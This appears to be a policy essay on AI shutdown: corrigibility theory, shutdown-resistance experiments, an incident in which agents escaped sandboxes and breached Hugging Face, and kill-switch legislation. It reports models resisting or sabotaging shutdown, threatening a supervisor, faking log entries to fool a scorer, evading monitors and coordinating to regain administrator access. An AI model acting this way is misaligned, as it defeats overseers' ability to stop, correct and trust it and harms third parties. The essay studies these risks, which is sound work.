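Even if Thornley's method works, Thorstad thinks it makes agents worse at their jobs. He compares them to a tax-dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid, ignoring that paying keeps him out of jail. In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins on a small grid and can extend its run from two moves to five. The trained agent picks a length at random and collects what it can in that time, even if the longer run offers vastly more coins.

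Thornley himself gives a more worrying example. An agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it steals, there is a 99% chance that people will shut it down before it can earn another $100. If it works, the chance is 1%. Working brings in about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but the agent steals because, whether or not it is shut down early, stealing brings in a dollar more than working would with the same shutdown time.

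Thornley had already considered an objection like the tax-dodger's. The dodger's reasoning fails because he prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, whereas Thornley's agent has no preference between the corresponding lives. That defends the agent's consistency but doesn't help the user. More practically, Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down, retrain it to dislike stealing, and repeat this for other bad habits. He also notes that a fully trained agent facing realistic choices wouldn't pick lengths at random, as the one on Thorstad's grid does. It would still ignore how its actions affect its survival, so some loss of performance would remain. Whether to accept that loss depends on how likely resistance is without the remedy, which is what Thorstad and Thornley disagree about.

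### Resistance from a learning rule

A system can also learn to avoid interruption without any plan to survive. For example, a warehouse robot might choose between a short route worth 10 points and a long one worth 7, and learn by averaging the points it has scored on each. Staff have to stop it on half of its trips along the short route, and it scores nothing for those trips. Its average for the short route falls to 5, so it switches to the long route, where nobody stops it.

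The robot has no concept of an off switch, but without the interruptions it would have kept to the short route. An engineer who tested the trained robot when no staff were around could miss their effect, because the robot would still take the long route. To find the cause, the engineer would have to train a second robot without interruptions and compare the two.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to keep interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise their 2016 work, an interruption temporarily forces the agent to follow a different policy. If there are some limits on how often this happens, "off-policy" learners, which can learn about one way of behaving while following another, still learn the best policy for their original rewards. In the warehouse, such a learner could still value the short route at 10 points. The designer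 fixes the problem by changing how the robot learns from being stopped, and a stronger off switch would not have helped.

This result ensures only that interruptions don't teach the agent to avoid them. An agent that can already predict a shutdown and plan around it may resist without having learned to from earlier interruptions.

### A switch outside the system

An external shutdown requirement, such as SB 1047's, places a duty on the developer without requiring any change to the agent's preferences. In terms of Thornley's theorem, the developer must ensure that the agent can't make a press of the shutdown button less likely by trying to prevent it. If the developer achieves this, the agent's goals no longer affect whether it stops, as is the case with MuZero.

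Thornley doubts that developers can rely on this. In a forum post also called *The shutdown problem*, he argues that denying agents the means to resist would be difficult and would make them less useful, because the web access and other tools they need for their work also let them interfere. Some of these means are hard to remove. An agent that can write to the person in charge of the switch can make promises or threats, or give a misleading reason to wait, even if the switch is wired separately.

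An agent's preferences and its off switch can support each other. The harder the switch is to defeat, the more often resisting will require the agent to give something up, which is the condition that Thornley's proof needs. The operators' judgment matters too. In the off-switch game example, the robot would do better to bypass its operators if they stopped good plans and allowed bad ones more than a third of the time.

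A requirement that developers be able to shut down their models would still serve a purpose even if they designed agents that accept shutdown. Thornley's agents would need an off switch more than most, because they take no care to avoid being shut down, and if they steal, his solution is to shut them down and retrain them.

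## What experiments show about models and shutdown

The theorems do not establish how real models behave when someone tries to stop them. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving a model an ordinary task and interrupting it.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched each new problem. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model answered later problems anyway. Discussing the 2026 version of the study, Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

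In those runs, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. Thorstad finds the result unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to comply even if doing so interfered with its current task, its rate fell to 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent only when they told the model that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

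This is resistance and not just a malfunction, because the models interfered with the shutdown mechanism after learning that it was about to stop them. But the notice also gave them time to act. They would not have had that time if an engineer had simply ended the program.

### Unclear instructions or a drive to survive

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using their own version of Palisade's test. They used a stricter measure, under which a model complied only if its next action was to request the next problem, so a model that paused to save its answers failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 percent of runs when it received only the shutdown notice, and in 84 percent when the prompt had told it in advance to allow a shutdown.

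In the remaining 16 percent, Gemini's written reasoning referred to completing the maths task, or at least to not losing its progress. The reasoning also often treated the notice as part of a puzzle, and in 89 percent of these failures it raised the question of whether the shutdown message belonged to the real challenge.

The team then rewrote the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that the model should allow it by requesting the next problem. Gemini's compliance rose to 100 percent in 1,000 runs. It stayed there when the team told Gemini that the shutdown would wipe it and that a newer model would replace it, which should have provoked a survival drive if Gemini had one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. With the original, vaguer prompt, all three models complied every time if the shutdown came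 after they had submitted their answers.

Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. The team also found that its own prompts worked better than Palisade's clarified ones. It argues that behaviour in this test depends too much on wording to be good evidence of a survival drive, though it doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. It sees the results as a warning about accidents more than about models with their own agenda.

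This is a persuasive argument against a survival drive, and Palisade doesn't really disagree. The title of its paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that the models had still reasoned as instrumental convergence predicts, avoiding shutdown because it would stop them from finishing. On this view, clear instructions outweighed that reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. A member of the team replied that a model can avoid shutdown for the sake of one task without having a general tendency to preserve itself. The two sides mostly disagree about what to expect from future models trained on longer tasks, and experiments with maths problems can't settle that.

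The psychologist Peter Marshall gives another reason for caution in an article relayed by Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*. He argues that a rabbit fleeing a fox and a model altering a shutdown script both act in ways that keep them going, but that this means something different for the rabbit, which exists only because its body constantly rebuilds itself. Marshall considers it an open question why some resistance remained in the larger experiment even after clear instructions.

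Ambiguous instructions are still a concern for anyone drafting a shutdown rule, because the developer's customers often write an agent's instructions, and they may never have thought about shutdown.

### The blackmail scenario

In a 2025 study published by Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude 4 a set of fictional emails. Claude could work out from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Explicit warnings against harmful behaviour did not eliminate such responses, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

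The experiment shows that a model can respond to a planned shutdown by threatening the person in charge of the shutdown. The usual objection is that the scenario is contrived, since few real inboxes contain a threat, a deadline and a means of blackmail, with little else to distract from them. The rate of blackmail in the experiment therefore doesn't indicate how often a model would resort to it at work.

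The best-documented case from ordinary use is milder. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI disclosed in October that an internal model assisting a researcher had read on Slack that a system update would shut down its instance. The model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It wrote handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption, asked for a missing access key, and then moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this was not yet misalignment, but that a model preparing for shutdowns could make other incidents more serious.

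### How 2026 models respond to a request to stop

The largest recent test is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which cut off recordings of agents at work at various points and inserted a request to stop. Some requests gave a reason, such as an emergency elsewhere or a budget that was nearly used up. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. Seven models each responded to 9,000 requests across two software benchmarks and a set of real developers' sessions.

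The models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of cases on one benchmark, 3.6 percent on the other and 1.4 percent in the developers' sessions. The table covers Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the most failures, and two smaller experiments. In one, the request arrived as plain text that the model could not verify. In the other, the researchers hid a request in a file or query result, where an agent should ignore it.

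| Model | Failed to stop, request checkable | Failed to stop, request not checkable | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

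Fable 5 failed to obey nearly a quarter of the shutdown requests it couldn't verify, but it obeyed all the ones it could. This looks more like wariness of instructions from unknown sources, which developers try to train into their models, than an attempt to keep running. Gemini has the opposite weakness, because anyone who can insert text into its files can probably shut it down.

Suspicion doesn't explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine, although these failures were less than 1 percent of all responses in those sessions. Some models gave priority to the task or to finishing work that was nearly done. Kimi responded to one budget warning by writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

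In most failures on the benchmarks, the model issued the next command for its task rather than refusing the request. A model that continues as if it had received no request is malfunctioning, while one that hurries to finish because a shutdown is coming may be resisting. Biyani and colleagues count both as non-compliance, so their rates overstate resistance to the requests. They also acknowledge that their agents had no way to prevent a request, which matters because an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score.

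Models resist more often in tests that let them interfere with the shutdown mechanism. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of runs when it was given only a warning, but in only 2 percent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* describes a maths task much like Palisade's, and adds that the researchers don't conclude that the model was consciously trying to avoid shutdown. The pattern Palisade found in 2025 therefore still appeared in a new model a year later, and a clear instruction still removed most of it.

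DeepSeek paid another Beijing firm, Concordia AI, to test its V4 Pro model and promised not to change or block the results. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that the model resisted shutdown in some cases but had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers. The August version was substantially safer than the April one.

American developers report progress on related behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers ask it to. Anthropic reports less self-initiated risky behaviour in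 Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how often either model resists shutdown.

Models may resist shutdown for reasons other than unfinished work. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) found that most instruction-tuned models were biased towards their own preservation when judging a possible replacement, especially one that was only slightly better. A Sonnet model had the lowest rate of bias, 3.5 percent. That study tested models' judgments rather than sabotage, but researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford did observe sabotage when they told agents to shut down another AI system. According to the Bulgarian news report *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 percent of cases. A drive to finish the assigned task can't easily explain this,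 because the agents' task was to carry out the shutdown.

### Thorstad's doubts about catastrophes

Thorstad doesn't dispute that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene. But he denies that the experiments justify concluding that such systems would resist even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe.

One of his reasons is that the models in Palisade's study did nothing harmful, let alone catastrophic. The blackmail scenario involves harm, but only to a fictional supervisor. Researchers could invent a scenario with higher stakes, but the result would mean little if the model recognised it as fiction.

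He also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. Later work partly addresses this concern. Fangcun found the same pattern in another model, and Biyani and colleagues found failures in three sets of software tasks. But all of these tasks involve maths or software, and failure rates differ widely even between similar settings. Qwen failed to stop 13 times as often on one benchmark as on the other.

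Thorstad attributes most of the problem to Grok 4 and thinks the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs with explicit instructions, but without them o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. The problem also isn't limited to one developer. In the 2026 test, Qwen did worst and Grok 4.6 was among the most compliant models.

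Finally, he points out that Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by clarifying its instructions, and recommends that people make shutdown requests clearly and give reasons. This is good advice, but someone trying to stop 10,000 agents from deleting files will probably type something short. In the developers' sessions, the models disobeyed the plainest request most often, which told them only to stop and not continue the task. They failed to stop 2.7 percent of the time, and Qwen 18.2 percent.

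Thorstad is right that none of these experiments measures the chance that a model would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But good behaviour in these tests can't rule out such resistance either. Biyani and colleagues tested only whether models resist shutdown in order to complete tasks from their prompts, and a model that had acquired harmful goals in training might behave differently.

### Using the figures without a theory of minds

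A regulator can use these results without deciding whether a model wants anything. Suppose the company with 10,000 coding agents tries to stop them by sending each one a message. If they fail to stop as often as Qwen did in the developers' sessions, 6.1 percent of the time, 610 agents will keep deleting files. At the average rate of 1.4 percent, 140 will. Four of the seven models had no failures in those sessions, but this doesn't guarantee that all 10,000 agents would stop. They would all run the same model and receive the same message, so if the model tends to misread it, many could fail together.

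The measured rates range from zero to 95 percent, depending on the model, whether it has unfinished work, whether it can reach the shutdown mechanism, and whether anyone has told it clearly that shutdown takes priority. No single rate would therefore be suitable for a law, but a regulator could require developers to test their own models under each of these conditions.

The tests would also have to resemble real work. A model that recognises a test might comply for that reason, or might treat the shutdown as a puzzle to solve, as Gemini sometimes did. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Their estimates averaged about 95 percent or higher for the benchmarks and 79 percent for the developers' sessions, close to the 81 percent they gave transcripts of genuine use.

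There is much less public evidence about how often deployed models interfere with shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to submit reports that would add to this evidence.

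## How a halt is carried out, and what each threat demands of it

To halt a model, a developer has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the model, stop it, and check that it has stopped. Delays in the first three steps made Knight Capital's accident so expensive. The fourth matters because a developer that wrongly thinks the model has stopped won't try again.

The Hugging Face incident is the best publicly documented case of an AI developer going through all four steps. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which they try to break into software, inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet connection. The agents escaped and, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI found evidence on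 July 20 that its own agents were responsible. The attack had been over for a week by then, so even an instant shutdown would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

OpenAI had not knowingly ended the attack either. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on July 12, but they did not learn why. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day.

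### Detecting the problem

A malfunctioning system usually doesn't hide the harm it causes. If coding agents are deleting customers' folders, the storage logs show a surge of deletions and customers complain. The developer needs alarms that respond to the harm and someone assigned to monitor them.

OpenAI had alarms of this kind, and they went off three times. On June 27 a security tool detected unusual scanning of the research network. On July 4 agents overloaded the internal service that supplied their software with so much traffic that it failed, which led to a second alert the next day. The third alert, on July 19, led to the halt.

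OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied them to these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then studied the incident and improved its monitoring for exactly this kind of behaviour.

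If a system might resist shutdown, the developer also needs evidence the system can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents they studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small faked entries. Their target was the test's automated scorer, not people, and the agents discussed this openly in their reasoning, which makes monitoring that reasoning effective. An agent trying to avoid shutdown might be less open, and the reasoning of OpenAI's newer model Astra is already less revealing.

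OpenAI's technical report states that no tampering attempt the company observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but its outside reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, found altered outputs in transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both can be true if the monitors use different records from those transcripts. Staff would need to know before an emergency which records they could trust.

### Deciding to stop

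The most harmful delay came before anyone decided to stop the evaluation. After the June 27 alert, OpenAI's responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that agents were using the software service to leave each other messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face.

After the second alert, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, but OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by July 8. In late May, another OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders handling the July alert did not understand the significance of this.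 According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

So the main obstacle was deciding to halt the runs, though poor detection contributed. A better sensor would not have changed the advice on June 27, but a rule that such an alarm automatically pauses the run would have. The whole problem could still be called a detection failure, because the responders did not recognize what the alarms meant. Carrying out the halt was not the main obstacle, at least at first, since OpenAI began ending the runs on July 19 once its staff had decided to.

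If a malfunction does harm slowly, a developer can look for the cause before shutting the system down. Waiting to investigate is riskier with a system that may resist, because it can use the delay to work against the shutdown.

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of a machine in OpenAI's research cluster, created an administrator account and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents were trying to prevent a halt, but those credentials would have helped agents that were.

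A developer that takes resistance seriously therefore needs to stop on weaker evidence, and to discuss the decision somewhere the agents can't read. OpenAI does the first for its most severe alerts. Staff who receive one must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company aims to notify them within 30 minutes of concerning activity being discovered, so a pause should follow within about an hour of the discovery. It is working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody responds, and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

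Automatic shutdown works for both threats, as long as agents can't alter the monitor or the trigger. It also avoids waiting for a person, who might be asleep or believe a reassuring message from the agents.

A government order would probably come later than any of this. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use the bill immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about intrusions that last two or three days. Companies therefore have reason to be ready to act before an order arrives, and the ability to stop a model remains just as useful.

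### What a developer can stop

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear what a kill switch would shut off. A developer has at least six options for a shutdown, and each can leave something running.

| What the developer stops | How | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| User access | Revoke customers' accounts and keys | Use by the developer's own staff and agents |
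| Inference | Unload the model from the machines that run it | Agent programs with actions still queued |
| Running agents | End their programs and revoke their credentials | Scheduled tasks, and accounts the agents have created |
| Training | End the training job | Use of versions saved earlier |
| A computing cluster | Disconnect the machines or cut their power | Copies on other clusters |
| Copies held by cloud partners | Have the partners shut them down | Anything a partner misses or refuses to stop |

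For a malfunction, the developer can start with the narrowest measure that might end the harm and widen it if that fails. Ending the coding agents' programs may be enough, and other customers can keep using the model. A system that resists might use the time before a wider measure, so it is better to start with something the agents can't reach, such as the cluster's outer network connection or the machines that run inference. The developer can deal with individual agents afterwards.

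OpenAI's responders combined several of these measures on July 20. They blocked the evaluation from running, cut the research machines off from most of the network, and removed six workloads and 22 administrator accounts, all of which the models had created. They also began rebuilding the whole cluster. If agents have only deleted files by mistake, a developer can usually restore the files and trust the machines, but if agents have had administrator access, the developer can't be sure what else they changed.

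Programs and credentials can also outlast the agents that made or found them. Some agents set up programs to send information to the other agents after their own runs had ended. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down only the model behind the Hugging Face attack would not have prevented this. A shutdown requirement that applies to each model separately, as SB 1047's did, can fail to cover programs and credentials that one model leaves behind and another can use.

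A halt also has to cover a whole group of agents. Wijk and colleagues found agents that took risks with their own tasks, and sometimes crashed their own runs, to gather information for the others. These agents were not trying to preserve themselves, but their joint project could continue without them, so training each agent to accept its own shutdown would not have been enough to end the project.

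Cloud partners are companies that run a developer's model on their own machines for their own customers. To stop these copies, the developer mostly needs a contract with the partner and a contact there who can be reached by phone, which should be enough for a malfunction. If the model resists being shut down, the partner's separate network is an advantage, because agents that had taken over the developer's network would not automatically control the partner's. But the partner also has to be able to confirm that an instruction to halt or restart really comes from the developer.

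A developer cannot shut down a model once it has published the weights, which is why open-weight developers objected so strongly to the first version of SB 1047. If a published model malfunctions, the developer can warn people and offer a corrected version, and most users will want to stop using a broken tool. The developer can't count on a thief to cooperate. A system that copied its own weights to an outside machine would pose much the same problem, so protection against resistance to shutdown has to include guarding the weights before anything goes wrong. OpenAI moved the affected models' weights into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations, but only after the attack.

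### Checking that the model has stopped

By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported that all workloads using the research prototype's model family were shut down. On July 25 the company stopped all training and inference of the prototype and of models derived from it, which is very close to what SB 1047 called a full shutdown. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had little traffic.

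This model was unusually easy to halt, because it had no customers and only a few OpenAI staff used it. OpenAI still took nine days after attribution to find the last known version. Some of that time went on decisions to widen the halt, so it doesn't measure how fast OpenAI could have acted. It is also unclear what remained to stop on July 25 if every workload had ended by July 23. But OpenAI seems to have lost track of the version it discovered on July 29, and so couldn't have shut it down earlier.

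For a malfunction, the developer should be able to tell whether the halt worked by checking a complete inventory and the traffic. The developer also needs to know why the activity ended. When the agents' runs stopped together on July 12, an observer watching only the message board might have concluded that someone had dealt with the problem. The July 6 rebuild also caused a lull because it wiped the old message board, but agents had a new one within days.

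If the system may resist, it could have altered the inventory and the traffic logs. The developer then needs measurements taken outside the machines it is checking, such as their power use or the traffic at a separate network gateway. These can confirm that the machines are idle, but they can't rule out a copy elsewhere.

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked whether its halt was complete. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour up to July 13, before the shutdown, and the terms of their review excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. Even within that scope, they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from what they published, although they report that it made no undisclosed redactions that were important to their conclusions.

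### Why a second switch may add little

A rough calculation shows how much resistance could change the value of an off switch. The numbers are invented. Suppose that the chance of an event serious enough to require a halt is 0.02 a year, and that the switch's probability of failure on demand is 1 percent. If every event is a malfunction, the yearly chance of an event that the developer can't stop is:

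0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

Now suppose that the system acts against the halt in 10 percent of events, and that the halt then fails half the time. The chance becomes:

0.02 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.00118

That is about 0.0012, nearly six times as high. Resistance occurs in a tenth of the events but causes about 85 percent of the failures to stop.

Adding a second, identical switch that breaks down independently of the first would lower the total by only about 15 percent. The malfunction part would fall a hundredfold, from 0.00018 to 0.0000018, but the resistance part would stay at 0.001 because anything the system does to defeat the first switch also defeats the second.

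This is correlated failure, meaning that a safeguard is more likely to fail in exactly the cases where the developer needs it. Other changes to the design help more:

| Design | Yearly chance of an unstopped event | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 0.00118 | |
| Two identical switches | 0.00100 | 15% |
| Two different switches, each of which resistance defeats half the time, independently | 0.00050 | 57% |
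| One switch, but resistance in 1% of events instead of 10% | 0.00030 | 75% |

The third row requires switches that share as little as possible, such as one that the developer's staff control and another at a separate data centre. The last row depends on how developers train their models. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the Hugging Face breach a failure of alignment (how its models behave) as much as of security. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

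The value of a second identical switch depends heavily on how often resistance occurs, which nobody knows. With these figures, resistance causes more failures than breakdowns do once it occurs in about 2 percent of events. If it occurs in only 0.1 percent, the second switch removes about 94 percent of the risk and is well worth buying. So people who agree that a developer needs a switch can still disagree about whether to buy a second one.

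The incident that makes a halt necessary can also prevent it, even if the model doesn't resist. On July 4, the agents' traffic brought down a service that OpenAI's researchers relied on. If a stop command had needed that service, the overload would have blocked it. A separate route for the stop command would help with an overload, but it helps less against agents that are skilled at gaining access, because the skill that makes an incident serious may also let them reach the controls. For example, agents read monitoring credentials on July 19, which is worrying even though they apparently never used them against a halt.

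### The halts of June, August and September

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how quickly a developer can cut off customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Fortune (2026) reported that it disabled both models for everyone late that evening. Its other models stayed available.

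Neither model had malfunctioned or resisted anything. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after a partner company, which CNN identified as Amazon, said it had found a way around Fable's guardrails. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. The order also let Anthropic keep running the models for its American staff. The episode is therefore good evidence about the first row of the table of things to stop, and weaker evidence about the other rows.

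It is also weak evidence of willingness to halt a model, because Anthropic was obeying a legal order. The company complied within hours despite disagreeing with the reasons, but that doesn't establish when it would withdraw a profitable model without being told to. Restarting was slower and more selective. Commerce let some approved organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models.

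In August, OpenAI voluntarily suspended reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. At the end of the month it was still delaying its largest planned run while it did smaller-scale training and tested its safeguards. The company reports significant costs and delays to its research, and it moved staff to security and safety work. In September it suspended training of its most capable models again.

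These pauses are better evidence of willingness to halt than the Fable suspension, although they came after a public embarrassment. Anthropic had by then dropped its own pledge to pause. The pauses are weak evidence of ability to halt, because a developer can end a training run it controls and keep the last saved version, and nothing about the August pause suggests that a model tried to stop OpenAI from doing so.

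### Drills, tests and outside checks

The simplest way to find out whether a halt works is to practise one. A developer could pick a model, stop it everywhere, time each step, and have people who weren't involved look for anything still running. Such a drill might well have revealed the version that OpenAI overlooked until July 29. It would also show whether the staff on call know they are allowed to stop an evaluation.

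OpenAI is building tools to identify and halt evaluations across the organisation by type of workload, agent or task, and is clarifying who can pause a run and who can approve restarting it. Its tests focus on whether models can break out of their sandboxes, and it will use its own models as attackers. Its published plan doesn't mention rehearsing a complete shutdown, which European trading firms must do every year for their algorithms.

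Drills with a cooperative model can measure the 1 percent in the calculation above, but not the 50 percent. To measure that, the developer needs an opposing team that tries to keep a harmless program running in a copy of the real system while another team tries to stop it. The result would only be a lower bound on the danger, because a future model might be better than the opposing team. Using the company's own models on that team takes few resources and is probably worthwhile, but they might miss the same flaws as the models that built or monitor the controls.

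According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic logs of cases in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. That would help companies detect problems and decide whether to halt a model, since OpenAI's early warnings in May and June were cases of agents misbehaving. But investigators who study why agents misbehaved won't necessarily check whether the company could have stopped them, so the review should cover shutdown separately.

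Thierer worries that a legal standard would become "a sort of false baseline of safety" that companies meet but never exceed. That is a real risk if the rule only requires a switch to exist. A rule requiring timed drills, with an outsider choosing the date and the model, would be harder to meet without being able to carry out a shutdown.

Outside checks become much harder if a government wants to verify that every developer has halted, including unwilling ones. Barnett and colleagues, of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined what several plans for halting dangerous AI activities would require. All the plans require substantial control over computing power, by tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting chip manufacture. Most also require keeping model weights from spreading.

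Most of the plans depend on technology that is not yet ready. Barnett and colleagues therefore want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon, since every year of untracked sales makes the chips harder to find later. They also list tracking personnel and surveilling AI research as possible measures, which go far beyond anything in SB 1047 or Lieu's bill. An international register of chips could help officials find the machines running a stolen or escaped copy of a model, but a company doesn't need one to stop its own malfunctioning model.

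## What a halt costs, and who may order one

Even when a halt works perfectly, customers lose a tool they rely on, and whoever can order the halt may do so wrongly. Both problems arise whatever kind of system the model is. A halt might also harm the system itself, but only if the system has interests. Some scholars argue that the threat of a halt gives a system a reason to resist, but this argument applies only if the system has goals.

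### The hospital that loses its tool

Size thresholds largely answer Rand Paul's question about whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription software. The U.S. House draft of Lieu's bill also exempts companies that offer their technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. But thresholds only determine who must build a switch, so they don't protect a hospital that depends on a large model when the developer turns it off.

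Paul also objected to the procedure. According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), he said the next day that it would be "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, and that Congress should first hear from people who work in it. He has a point, since hospitals know better than most senators do which tools they can do without.

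Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a model to flag dangerous drug combinations. Of every ten dangerous prescriptions, the model catches nine, an earlier version catches seven, and pharmacists working alone catch five. If the developer halts the model, the pharmacy misses four more in every ten, or two more if it can go back to the earlier version. But if an update breaks the model so that it catches only two, and the pharmacists trust it when it flags nothing, patients are safer with the model off.

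The hardest case is when a model fails in one use but works well in another. It might check prescriptions correctly while the coding agents it drives delete other customers' files. If the developer halts the model everywhere, patients lose the prescription checks because of a problem that never affected them.

Graduated measures are the best answer to this. Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use, so the developer could stop the coding agents without cutting off the pharmacy. Some of this technology is already on sale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

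The hospital loses as much from a full halt whether the model is broken or resisting shutdown, but the less disruptive alternatives are riskier if it is resisting. Going back to an earlier version fixes a bug that came with an update, but it may not remove a tendency to resist, because the developer probably trained both versions in much the same way. A partial halt leaves a resisting system running somewhere, with time to react.

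The draft requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rule. An emergency order, however, only has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy of such incident", which doesn't mention the people who rely on the model. A court might interpret "proportionate" to include them, but Congress could easily add them to the text.

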